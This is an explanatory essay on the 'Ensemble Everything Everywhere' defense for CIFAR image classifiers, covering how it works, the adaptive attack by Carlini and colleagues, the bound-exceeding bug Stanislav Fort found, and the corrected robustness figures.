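# The Evaluation of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense by Nicholas Carlini and Colleagues, and Stanislav Fort's Response

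## How does the defense work, and what did its authors claim?

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a method for making image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024), both then at Google DeepMind, proposed it that August in *Ensemble everything everywhere* and reported results that matched or beat the best on record. In November, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and senior author Florian Tramèr (2024) reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that an attack built for this defense cut its accuracy to 3.5% on one standard set of images and 0.3% on another. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their code had altered the images by far more than the test allows.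 The group accepted this and released a corrected version in February 2025. That version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), put the remaining accuracy at 11% and 14%.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading model labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the picture, the same model labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

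Attackers find such a change with the same tools used to train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. The gradient is the direction in which changing the pixel values raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and, after each step, brings the picture back within a permitted distance of the original.

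The permitted distance in this dispute is an L-infinity bound of 8/255, which means the attacker may change every pixel value at once, but none by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. The pictures come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard datasets with 10 and 100 classes. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker can change 3,072 values.

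Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack within the bound. Robust accuracy is an upper estimate, since a stronger attack may lower it. The two can differ greatly. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defenses by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

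The leaderboard relies on AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), combining two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

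Most defenses near the top of the leaderboard use adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images with their correct labels. This works, but the developer has to keep generating attacks throughout training. Zhang and colleagues count two other established approaches. One computes a provable lower limit on a model's robustness. The other, randomized smoothing, combines the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the image, often around 1,000. The proposal attracted attention because it would have been a fourth approach, one that needed neither adversarial training nor a thousand predictions per image.

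### A stack of four resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a difference between human and machine vision. The human eye constantly makes small involuntary movements, and its resolution and colour sensitivity fall off away from the centre of view, so the brain receives a long series of shifted and blurred versions of a scene. A standard classifier receives a single sharp picture with a label.

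The defense imitates this. It makes four versions of the input, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges the smaller ones back to 32. It adds random noise to each version at the reduced size and again at full size. It also shifts each version at random by up to three pixels in each direction and makes small random changes to its contrast and colour. The four versions, with three colour channels each, then go into the network together as one input with twelve channels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan say this reduces the space in which an attacker can work.

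Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with ResNet152, a widely used image network already trained on the large ImageNet collection. They replaced its first layer with one that accepts twelve channels and its last with one for the CIFAR classes, then trained the whole network for a few more epochs, or passes through the data. The learning rate had to be small, because larger ones could give good clean accuracy but not robustness.

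The defense draws new noise and shifts on every run, so it can give the same picture different labels. This complicates any measurement of the defense, including its authors' own.

### Predictions from the middle of the network

A deep network processes an image in layers, and normally only the last layer produces a classification. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attached a linear classifier to each intermediate layer and trained it to predict the class from that layer's activations alone. They then attacked the network in the usual way, through its final output, and examined how the attack affected the earlier layers.

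The attack hardly changed the earlier layers' predictions. In a test with 128 attacked CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell steeply only in the last few layers, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only there. Most layers still classified a picture of a dog as a dog even when the network's final output was "car".

In a further test with 512 attacks, Fort and Lakshminarayanan targeted single layers near the beginning, middle and end of the network. Accuracy dropped to zero at the attacked layer, but the damage was mostly limited to nearby layers. Attacks on early layers had little effect on middle and late ones, and attacks on late layers had little effect on early ones. Fort also presented the finding separately in a workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*.

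This suggested a self-ensemble, a single network whose intermediate layers each make a prediction. The defense combines these predictions, so an attacker would have to mislead many layers at once, in a consistent way. The experiments show that an attack on one layer does not spread to the others, but not how hard it is to attack all the layers together, as an attacker who knows the defense would.

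### CrossMax

How the defense combines the predictions matters, because the obvious method, taking the mean, is easy to exploit. One layer with a sufficiently extreme score can outweigh all the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan looked for a remedy in the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. Their rule, CrossMax, has three steps:

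- From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
- From each class's resulting scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives to that class.
- For each class, take the score at a fixed rank, such as the second highest, and choose the class where this score is largest.

Suppose three layers each score a picture of a cat for the classes cat, dog and car, and an attack has distorted the third layer's scores.

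| Layer | Original scores (cat, dog, car) | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 1 | 0, −3, −3 | 0, −1, −3 |
| 3 (misled) | 0, 1, 20 | −20, −19, 0 | −20, −17, 0 |

The original scores average 3 for cat, about 1.7 for dog and 7.3 for car, so averaging selects car because of a single layer. With CrossMax, the second-highest scores in the last column are 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −3 for car, so the result is cat. The first subtraction sets every layer's top score to 0, so the 20 counts no more than the top score from any other layer.

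The released code takes the third-highest score. In a toy case with three layers, that would be the lowest score, and car would win after all, with −4 against −17 for dog and −20 for cat. The rule therefore works only if there are a good number of layers that the attack has not reached. The full defense uses all 54 ResNet152 layers for which Fort counts predictions.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked that both subtractions were necessary, using an ensemble of ten separate small networks and a milder bound of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the order above. It was 4% with neither subtraction or only the first, and 0% with only the second or with both in reverse order.

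They also looked for signs of gradient masking, in which a defense's gradients don't point towards adversarial examples that exist, so gradient-based attacks fail. They reasoned that if the fixed-rank step were masking gradients, replacing it with a plain mean should make the robustness collapse. On a CIFAR-100 model, robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they concluded that accidental masking was very unlikely. The check was weak because the model had also undergone some adversarial training, which could have kept its robust accuracy up regardless of what CrossMax did. Zhang and colleagues later found that CrossMax does mask gradients.

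### The reported results

The best-known results reported in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" are robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Light adversarial training with a quick one-step attack raised them to about 78% and 51%. The best entries on the leaderboard at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%.

All four figures are for an ensemble of three self-ensembles, which are separately trained networks whose combined outputs go through CrossMax again. A single self-ensemble did worse, especially on CIFAR-10. The table gives Fort and Lakshminarayanan's reported results for both.

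| Dataset | Adversarial training | Model | Test images | Clean accuracy | Headline robust accuracy | After both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | Single self-ensemble | 128 | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | Three self-ensembles | 128 | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | Single self-ensemble | 128 | 84.58% | 67.94% | 54.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | Three self-ensembles | 128 | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% |
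| CIFAR-100 | No | Single self-ensemble | 512 | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | Three self-ensembles | 512 | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | Single self-ensemble | 512 | 58.93% | 47.85% | 33.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | Three self-ensembles | 512 | 61.17% | 51.28% | 43.04% |

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack meant for models with random components. It runs two variants of PGD in sequence and averages the gradients over several random runs of the model. They applied it only at the end, without adjusting the defense to it.

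Most of the CIFAR-10 results come from tests on 128 images. The exception is a smaller network, ResNet18, which Fort and his coauthor trained from scratch to show that the effect did not depend on ImageNet. They tested it on 1,024 images and reported a robust accuracy of 64.06%. In a test on 128 images, each image changes the accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, and the standard error of a result near 72% is about 4 points. That sample is too small to distinguish 71.88% from the leaderboard's 73.71%, and the 78.13% result exceeds the leaderboard figure by only slightly more than one standard error.

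In the last two columns of the table, the headline figure is higher than the figure after the attacks in every row, whereas the two would be the same for an ordinary classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan define the headline figure as the network's accuracy when the attacked images are fed back into it. They do not define the other figures, but these are labeled with the names of the two attacks and never rise from one attack to the next. Both features are consistent with the running figure that AutoAttack prints as it works, which is the share of images that the model has classified correctly every time so far.

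The running count and the headline figure can differ when the model is randomized. AutoAttack tests each attacked image on a single run and counts it as a failure if the model misclassifies it, though the model may classify the same image correctly when tested again with new random noise. The running count therefore penalizes a randomized defense for a single unlucky draw. The headline figure, however, probably overstates robustness. AutoAttack returns the original image if no attack succeeds on the run it scores, and it does not attack images that the model misclassified at the outset. If Fort and Lakshminarayanan fed AutoAttack's own output back to the model, they were partly measuring accuracy on clean images.

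Most of the claimed records depend on which column is used. By the headline figures, the defense led on CIFAR-100 by about 5 points without adversarial training and about 9 points with it, and on CIFAR-10 by about 4 points with adversarial training. By the running count, it leads only on CIFAR-100 with adversarial training, at 43.04% against 42.67%. The defense also could not have entered the leaderboard in this form, because Croce and colleagues accept only models that always give the same output for the same input. They argue that randomness often makes gradient-based attacks harder without making a model much more robust.

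The strongest models behind these figures were never released. Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with Fort's public code and measured robust accuracies under AutoAttack of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, which they used as baselines for their own attack.

### Attacks that people can recognize

Fort and Lakshminarayanan supported their case with benchmark figures and with what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will be robust if the attacks that fool it usually make changes a person can recognize and understand. Attacks on ordinary classifiers look like noise. They reasoned that if the only way to make a model answer "apple" is to draw something like an apple, the model must be using much the same features as a person.

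To test this, they started from a uniform grey picture and changed it over 400 gradient steps to raise the score of a chosen class. This produces meaningless patterns with an ordinary network, but with their model it produced recognizable pictures. They printed four for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 to show that they had not picked the best ones. In another trial, they let the attack change existing photographs by up to 128/255. A pear became two apples when the attack added an edge down the middle, and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain.

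These changes are many times larger than 8/255. They show what the model responds to when an attacker can alter an image heavily, whereas robust accuracy measures how well it classifies images under very small changes. Whether the response to large changes is evidence of robust accuracy became a point of dispute.

### Why Fort took up the problem

Fort gave his reasons in a post in August 2024, shortly after the paper. He compared adversarial examples with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In both cases, he argued, people are trying to pass on to a machine something they know only implicitly: how to recognize what is in a scene, or what they value. The transfer appears to have gone very well in tests on fixed sets of examples. But when inputs have thousands of dimensions, failures can be too rare to meet by chance yet numerous enough that anyone who searches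 will find one. In his view, adversarial training removes these failures one by one and cannot keep up as images get larger and the number of classes grows. He estimated that his own method needed between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual computation. He thought that vision was the easier of the two problems, with good benchmarks already in place, and that researchers would have to solve it on the way to alignment.

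In support, he quoted Carlini as telling an AI safety workshop that his own field had produced more than 9,000 papers in a decade and "got nowhere", and that his listeners had a harder problem and less time. The transcript of *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* has the milder wording "very limited progress" and "maybe less time".

Fort drew from this record the need for a concerted effort to solve adversarial examples in vision. Carlini instead advised alignment researchers to choose problems that do not include adversarial examples, because otherwise they would lose. He did see one advantage in the image problem: defenses are easy to check, and he said he could tell in two days whether a new one works.

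## Does the defense withstand an attack designed for it?

Most of the robustness that AutoAttack had measured disappeared once the attackers took account of how the defense works. In their corrected report, Zhang and colleagues cut robust accuracy from 61.8% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.8% on CIFAR-100, while keeping every change within the 8/255 bound. A separate attack by three authors who joined for the corrected version gave similar results. The defense does seem to have some effect, since an ordinary classifier scores about zero even under AutoAttack.

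### How a defense can mislead gradient attacks

PGD uses the gradient to find small changes to the input that raise the loss. On an ordinary classifier, each small step along the gradient raises the loss roughly as predicted. With gradient masking, the gradient may be zero, change randomly between runs, or predict the loss accurately only over a tiny distance. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples that exist within the bound, so robust accuracy looks high.

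The resulting error can be large. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of an image classifier and trained it briefly. They then built an ensemble that picks one of three such models at random for each prediction. When the classifiers were adversarially trained, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 18.2% under an attack that used full knowledge of the models.

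No part of those models obviously blocks gradients, and randomness made the problem harder to detect. AutoAttack normally includes an attack that uses only the model's outputs, which can partly overcome gradient masking. Boytsov and colleagues found that random switching between models defeats that attack too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the AutoAttack version for randomized models, which omits the output-only attack and uses only gradients.

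The models of Boytsov and colleagues acquired their apparent robustness after an epoch or less of training at a very small learning rate. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also needed a small learning rate, and they found that robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined. The two methods differ too much for this similarity to prove anything about the cause, but it was a reason to check for masking.

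### Evidence of masking

Zhang and colleagues first plotted the loss for small changes to an image. The loss surface was full of spikes when the defense's randomness was on, but it became smoother when they fixed the random draws or averaged the loss over many of them.

This is unsurprising given the size of the random changes. On a scale where the full pixel range is 1, the defense adds noise of strength 0.1, while the attacker may change each pixel by only about 0.03. A new random draw can therefore change the loss more than the attacker's changes do. The plots show that randomness is one source of masking, but not how many adversarial examples a better attack would find.

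Zhang and colleagues then tested the original evaluation itself, using a method from Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Carlini and Tramèr were among that paper's authors. The method modifies a defended model so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then checks whether the attack can find it. For each test image, it works as follows:

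- Generate many slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted bound and some exactly at its edge.
- Run them through the defended network, leaving out its final classification step.
- Train a new two-class readout on the results, with the original image and the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in the other.
- Keep the image only if the readout separates the two groups perfectly. Every edge copy is then an adversarial example for the modified model.
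- Run the attack under examination and record whether it finds any adversarial example within the bound.

A purely random search is the control, because a test that random guessing can pass is useless for judging an attack. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defenses, and 11 failed.

The original evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" found the planted adversarial example in only 60% of cases. In the other 40%, it would have counted the model as robust on an image that had an adversarial example.

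This is strong evidence against the evaluation, but weaker evidence against the defense. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed test to an error in a proof, which removes the reason to believe the theorem without showing that it is false. They also warn that even a good attack can fail a test that is too hard. Someone had to build a stronger attack to find out how far off the original figures were.

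### What the original check for masking could show

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had thought masking was very unlikely, because robust accuracy did not collapse when they replaced CrossMax's ranking step with a mean. This check had at least one other weakness besides the adversarial training of the model they tested.

They used the same kind of gradient attack on both versions, one with CrossMax and one with the mean. Replacing CrossMax with the mean should lower robust accuracy if CrossMax makes the model more robust, but also if CrossMax only hides the gradient, because the mean exposes the gradient to the attack. The drop of about 19 points that they measured fits both explanations. The comparison did not test the defense's random noise and shifts, so it could not show whether those mask the gradient.

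The sample was probably small as well. In the full comparison, the robust accuracies for all ten ways of combining the layers are whole multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test images. With that many images, a result near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points.

A more informative check would have been to attack the version that uses the mean and test the resulting images on the version with CrossMax. If CrossMax were truly more robust, the version using it should classify many of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues made this transfer the central step of their attack.

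### Why CrossMax hinders gradients

The difficulty follows from the CrossMax algorithm. The first subtraction sets each layer's top score to 0. For a given class *c*, let a₁(*c*), a₂(*c*) and a₃(*c*) be the highest, second-highest and third-highest scores that any layers give it at this stage. The second subtraction takes a₁(*c*) away from every layer's score for that class, so it leaves the ranking of the layers unchanged. With the third-highest score, as in the released code, the final result is:

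score(*c*) = a₃(*c*) − a₁(*c*)

The score for each class depends on the predictions of only two of the 54 layers the full defense uses, and the other 52 contribute nothing to that class's gradient. A small change to the picture can put a different layer in third place, and the gradient then switches to that layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan regarded this as a strength and described it as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup" for the attacker.

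The toy example from the previous section shows further problems. It has three layers and uses the second-highest score, so the final score is a₂(*c*) − a₁(*c*). After the first subtraction, the scores for (cat, dog, car) are (0, −2, −4) in layer 1, (0, −3, −3) in layer 2 and (−20, −19, 0) in layer 3.

Cat is the correct class. Layers 1 and 2 both rank it first, so both give it exactly 0 and its final score is 0. If an attack makes these layers slightly less confident in cat, they still rank it first and its score stays at 0. The gradient of cat's score is therefore zero, so the attacker can't use it to find out how to lower that score.

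The gradient for "dog" is misleading. The score for "dog" is −3 − (−2) = −1, where the −3 comes from layer 2 and the −2 from layer 1. Following the gradient raises this score both by making layer 2 favour "dog" more and by making layer 1 favour it less. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" will therefore push layer 1, the layer closest to giving that answer, back towards "cat".

Averaging the layers' scores avoids these problems. Every layer then contributes to the gradient at every step, always in the direction that helps the attack, and there is no ranking to change abruptly. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a copy of the defense with the same trained network but a mean in place of CrossMax. They ran PGD on the copy and tested the resulting images on the real defense. Using images made to fool one model against another is called a transfer attack. It is fair here because the rules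 limit only how much the attacker may change an image.

The transfer works because the mean and CrossMax depend on the same layers. If an image misleads most of them at once, CrossMax has few correct predictions to draw on. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had shown that an attack on one layer usually does not mislead distant layers, but the transfer attack shows that a single small change to an image can mislead many layers at once.

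### The corrected results

The table gives the accuracies from the corrected report. Each row from PGD to the further standard steps adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With transfer from the averaged copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With expectation over transformation | 27.5% | 19.5% |
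| With further standard steps | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Separate APGD attack | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD, so it would normally do better. This alone suggests that AutoAttack's figures for the defense's robustness were too high.

Transfer from the averaged copy removed another 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues then added expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many random runs before each step. A gradient from a single run shows how to fool the model under one draw of noise and shifts, while the average is closer to a direction that works for most draws.

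EoT lowered accuracy by only about 5 and 3 points. That could mean that CrossMax masked gradients more than the randomness did, but EoT might have accounted for more of the fall in accuracy if Zhang and colleagues had added it before the transfer.

Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein contributed the separate attack. It uses APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically. Robust accuracies were far lower under this attack than under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had also created.

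Taking the better of the two attacks on each image lowers accuracy only slightly, to 10.9% and 13.6%. The attacks evidently failed on almost the same images, since only about 2% would have survived both if the failures were unrelated. Those images may be hard to attack within the bound, or the two attacks may share a weakness, since both follow gradients. The remaining accuracy is still an upper estimate of the defense's robustness.

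This is far below the best defenses on the RobustBench leaderboard. In April 2026, the leader on CIFAR-10 was still the one from when the defense appeared, an adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The leader on CIFAR-100 was a network by Wang and colleagues, with 75.22% clean accuracy and a best known robust accuracy of 42.66%.

Adaptive attacks have lowered other results on the leaderboard by much less. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to each of these leading networks, scored 75.28% and 44.78% under AutoAttack. Its scores fell to 73.10% and 42.25% under attacks that compute gradients using a smooth substitute for a component that is hard to differentiate. These are drops of 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with about 50 and 34 for "Ensemble Everything Everywhere".

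### How far the results can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images, so their results have a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 6.5% to 19% for the CIFAR-10 result of 11.3%, and about 8.5% to 22% for the CIFAR-100 result of 13.8%.

The report's ± figures give the spread over ten runs, which reflects the randomness of the defense and the attack. They don't include the uncertainty from the choice of these 100 images.

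The sample is too small to show whether the defense is more robust on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, or which of the two final attacks is stronger in general. The main finding is much more secure, because the fall of 34 to 50 points and the gap to the leading defenses are both many times the sampling error.

The choice of model is a more serious limitation. Zhang and colleagues trained a single self-ensemble with the released code. Fort objected that this code was a quick demonstration and that the full 54-layer version is significantly stronger. He measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% for that version on CIFAR-100, using his own attack kept within the bound.

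That figure is compatible with some advantage for the larger model, but 20% is also within the sampling range of the smaller model's result. If the true value is close to 20%, it is less than half of the 46.29% originally reported for a single self-ensemble. Fort's result is also an upper estimate, and another attacker might have lowered it further.

The model that Zhang and colleagues trained also doesn't look weak by the original measurements. Its clean accuracy was close to that of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's single self-ensemble, and it scored higher under AutoAttack on both datasets. The AutoAttack results are no evidence that it was much easier to break than the full version.

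In their corrected report, Carlini and his colleagues could not test the unreleased models behind the original paper's best results. An attacker could presumably replace CrossMax with a mean in the combination of three self-ensembles too, but nobody has measured how well that works. The adversarially trained versions would probably keep more of their accuracy, because adversarial training itself provides robustness.

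No independent group appears to have re-evaluated the defense since February 2025. Shortly before then, Yahya Jabary experimented with the released implementation for a master's thesis at TU Wien and ETH Zurich. In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) found the approach promising but concluded that "zero-cost robustness" could not yet be achieved without adversarial training.

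## What did Fort find wrong, and which of his objections remain?

Fort was right that the near-zero accuracies in the first report came from an attack that exceeded the 8/255 limit. Correcting the error raised the defense's accuracy under attack by 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on CIFAR-100. Fort also objects that a larger version of the defense is stronger, and that some successful attacks also change what people see in the image. Both objections are plausible, but he has published little evidence for either.

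### From the first report to the correction

Zhang and his coauthors published the first report on 22 November 2024, and Tramèr announced it on Bluesky three days later (floriantramer.bsky.social, 2024). Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who later became coauthors of the corrected report, posted comments about the defense on OpenReview, a website for public reviews of conference submissions.

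Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of every change to the images, and his results did not match the group's. He then read the group's code in a private repository and found that the changes were growing beyond the limit. Zhang agreed by email on 10 December.

Two days later, Fort wrote publicly that he had found a "fatal flaw" in the paper and that people were already quoting it on OpenReview. Tramèr replied within ten minutes. He called the error "an unfortunate mistake" and apologized, but he did not think it changed the conclusions drastically. He wrote on Bluesky (floriantramer.bsky.social) that the transfer attack still showed significant gradient masking and that robustness on the CIFAR datasets was "at most in the 15% range".

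Tramèr gave no source for that estimate. It did not come from the unaffected part of the first report, which supported only 27.5% and 19.5%. He may have been thinking of the attack by Schlarmann and his coauthors, which left 13.8% and 15.9% in the corrected report. The final figures of 11.3% and 13.8% agree with his estimate.

Fort published his note on 22 January 2025. Zhang and colleagues released the corrected report on 4 February, nearly eight weeks after Tramèr's apology, noting the bug and thanking Fort for finding it. The first report had remained the current version until then.

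### How the attack exceeded the limit

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the picture the previous round produced. This is legitimate as long as the code measures the limit from the original picture, but the group's code measured it from each round's starting picture.

For example, an attacker may change a pixel value of 50 to anything from 42 to 58. If the first round changed it to 58, the code allowed anything from 50 to 66 in the second round. After 20 rounds, the value could reach 210.

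The mistake was in the outer loop, which passed the altered picture back to the PGD function as if it were the original. The function was correct and kept each round's result within 8/255 of the picture it received, so checking a single round would not have revealed the mistake.

Fort ran the code and measured the largest change to any pixel value after each of the first four rounds.

| Rounds completed | Largest change the code allowed | Largest change Fort measured |
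|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | about 8/255 |
| 2 | 16/255 | 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 24/255 | 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 32/255 | 30.5/255 |
| 20 | 160/255 | not given |

The measured changes are slightly below the maximum. A change reaches the maximum only if at least one pixel value moves the full distance in the same direction in every round.

Fort illustrated the error with an attacked picture that differs from the original by 83/255, a little over ten times the limit of 8/255. Each round can add at most 8/255, so a difference that large takes at least 11 rounds. The often repeated factor of twenty is the maximum the code could allow after all 20 rounds.

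Robust accuracy means little for changes this large. After 16 rounds, the code allowed changes of 128/255, enough to turn every picture into the same flat grey, so that neither a classifier nor a person could tell what it had shown. After 20 rounds, an attacker could replace any picture with any other whose pixel values all lie between 95 and 160, such as a low-contrast photograph of a truck.

### How much of the first report survived

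The results for AutoAttack, PGD, the transfer attack and expectation over transformation (EoT) are identical in the two reports. Zhang and colleagues replaced only the last two steps of their attack.

| Stage | CIFAR-10, first report | CIFAR-10, corrected | CIFAR-100, first report | CIFAR-100, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 61.8% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| Attack up to EoT | 27.5% | 27.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
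| Complete attack | 3.5% | 11.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |

Even without the faulty steps, the results available in November showed the defense losing more than half of its measured robustness on both datasets. The evidence for gradient masking does not depend on those steps either, because it comes from the loss surface, the test with planted adversarial examples and the transfer attack.

The error mattered more on CIFAR-100, where the original final steps appeared to remove 19 points after EoT, while their replacements removed only 6. Most of the final steps' apparent effect on CIFAR-100 had therefore come from breaking the limit. On CIFAR-10, the original steps appeared to remove 24 points and the replacements removed 16.

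The group also dropped "Is Not Robust" from the title and put the new figures in the abstract. The group still concludes there that the defense is not robust and that the defense's randomness and way of combining predictions cause severe gradient masking.

Fort's word "fatal" fits the claim that almost no robustness was left. He concluded in his note that the defense's robustness is "non-trivial" and much higher than first reported. The corrected figures support both points, but they don't restore the original claims.

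### The 54-layer version

Fort also objects that the group attacked a demonstration model instead of the full 54-layer version, for which he measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

A larger self-ensemble could well be harder to attack. Jabary, who worked with the released implementation, plotted results for only seven layers, so the full version may combine several times as many predictions as the demonstration. But the predictions from 54 layers are not independent. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on one layer also damages its neighbours, so adding a layer between two existing ones probably gives little extra protection.

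Fort's note omits the number of test images, the number of attack steps and the other settings, and does not specify whether he used a transfer from an averaged copy. That step lowered the smaller model's figure by about 12 points, so if Fort left it out, adding it could lower his figure considerably.

Sampling error could also explain the gap of about 6 points between the two models. If they were tested on separate sets of images, each set would need roughly 300 images for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error.

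Nobody else can run the comparison until Fort releases the larger model's weights. Until then, his result is a reason to test that model, but only weak evidence that it is much more robust than the one Carlini's group attacked.

Jabary's thesis, dated three weeks before Fort's note, gives some outside evidence about the design. Jabary added PGD to the attacks after taking advice from Carlini, among others. He compared models trained with noise, shuffled resolutions and light adversarial training to models trained without any of these. PGD could reduce the accuracy of the models trained without them to nearly zero when it targeted the final layer or an intermediate one. Attacks on the combined prediction were generally ineffective.

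This pattern is what one would expect whether CrossMax masks gradients or really helps. The experiment can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the adversarial training, because the main comparison used either all three additions or none. Jabary also ran the main tests only on CIFAR-10, and warned that it is an easier dataset and not representative.

### Attacks that also change what people see

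Fort's other objection is that testing robust accuracy at 8/255 relies on the assumption that such a small change never alters what a picture shows. If a change makes a house look like a road to people, then "road" is the right label, and the benchmark is wrong to count it as a failure.

Fort reports that successful attacks on his 54-layer model affected human perception in this way "not infrequently". He showed two of them in a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. One had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road", and the other had changed it from "sea" to "mountain". Choosing from a limited set of classes, the audience overwhelmingly agreed with the model's new answers.

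Two images can show that the effect exists but not how common it is, and Fort does not explain how he selected them or how many people answered. His note also reports no comparison with the unaltered pictures. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels across, and some are hard to recognize even unaltered, so a viewer who has to pick from a short list may choose "mountain" for a blurred seascape either way.

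Researchers have run better controlled experiments on related questions. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini described one in which people saw each picture for 100 milliseconds. The experimenters altered some pictures to fool a group of neural networks and added random noise of the same size to others. People mislabeled the pictures altered to fool the networks more often, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance would have had the same effect.

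The result supports Fort's general point that adversarial changes can carry meaning for people, but it applies to images seen only briefly. Carlini suggested that people with more time also use context and think further about what they see. He doubted that a thousand attempts of the kind that fools a neural network would fool him.

Bartoldson and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, came closer to the disputed question in a small study. They asked people to classify images that AutoAttack had altered within the 8/255 limit and that had fooled the network. They estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%, because some attacks produce pictures that no longer match their original labels.

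Fort therefore has a good case against treating 100% as the achievable score, but the effect would have to be much larger than estimated to rescue his defense. On CIFAR-10, the corrected attack reduced accuracy from 88.9% to 11.3%, succeeding on about 78 of every 100 images. To bring robust accuracy back to the 61.8% measured with AutoAttack, people would have to see the new class in about 50 of those 78. On CIFAR-100, they would have to see it in about 34 of 50. That is about two thirds of the successful attacks on each dataset, whereas the estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues implies a problem with roughly one attacked image in ten.

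That estimate comes from attacks on a different model, and the share could be higher for Fort's. But a fair benchmark would have to make the same allowance for every defense. Adversarially trained models would benefit too, since attacks on them also tend to produce changes that people can recognize. A new scoring rule could therefore raise all the scores without changing the ranking much.

### Do recognizable attacks mean a robust model?

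The same question bears on the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, according to which recognizable attacks are a sign of a robust model. A model's gradients are called perceptually aligned when following them produces changes that people can recognize. Tramèr wrote on floriantramer.bsky.social, when he announced the first report, that the defense has these gradients "just like adversarial training", and that people had been excited about it. Zhang and colleagues connect this with work by Ganz and colleagues on whether perceptually aligned gradients imply robustness.

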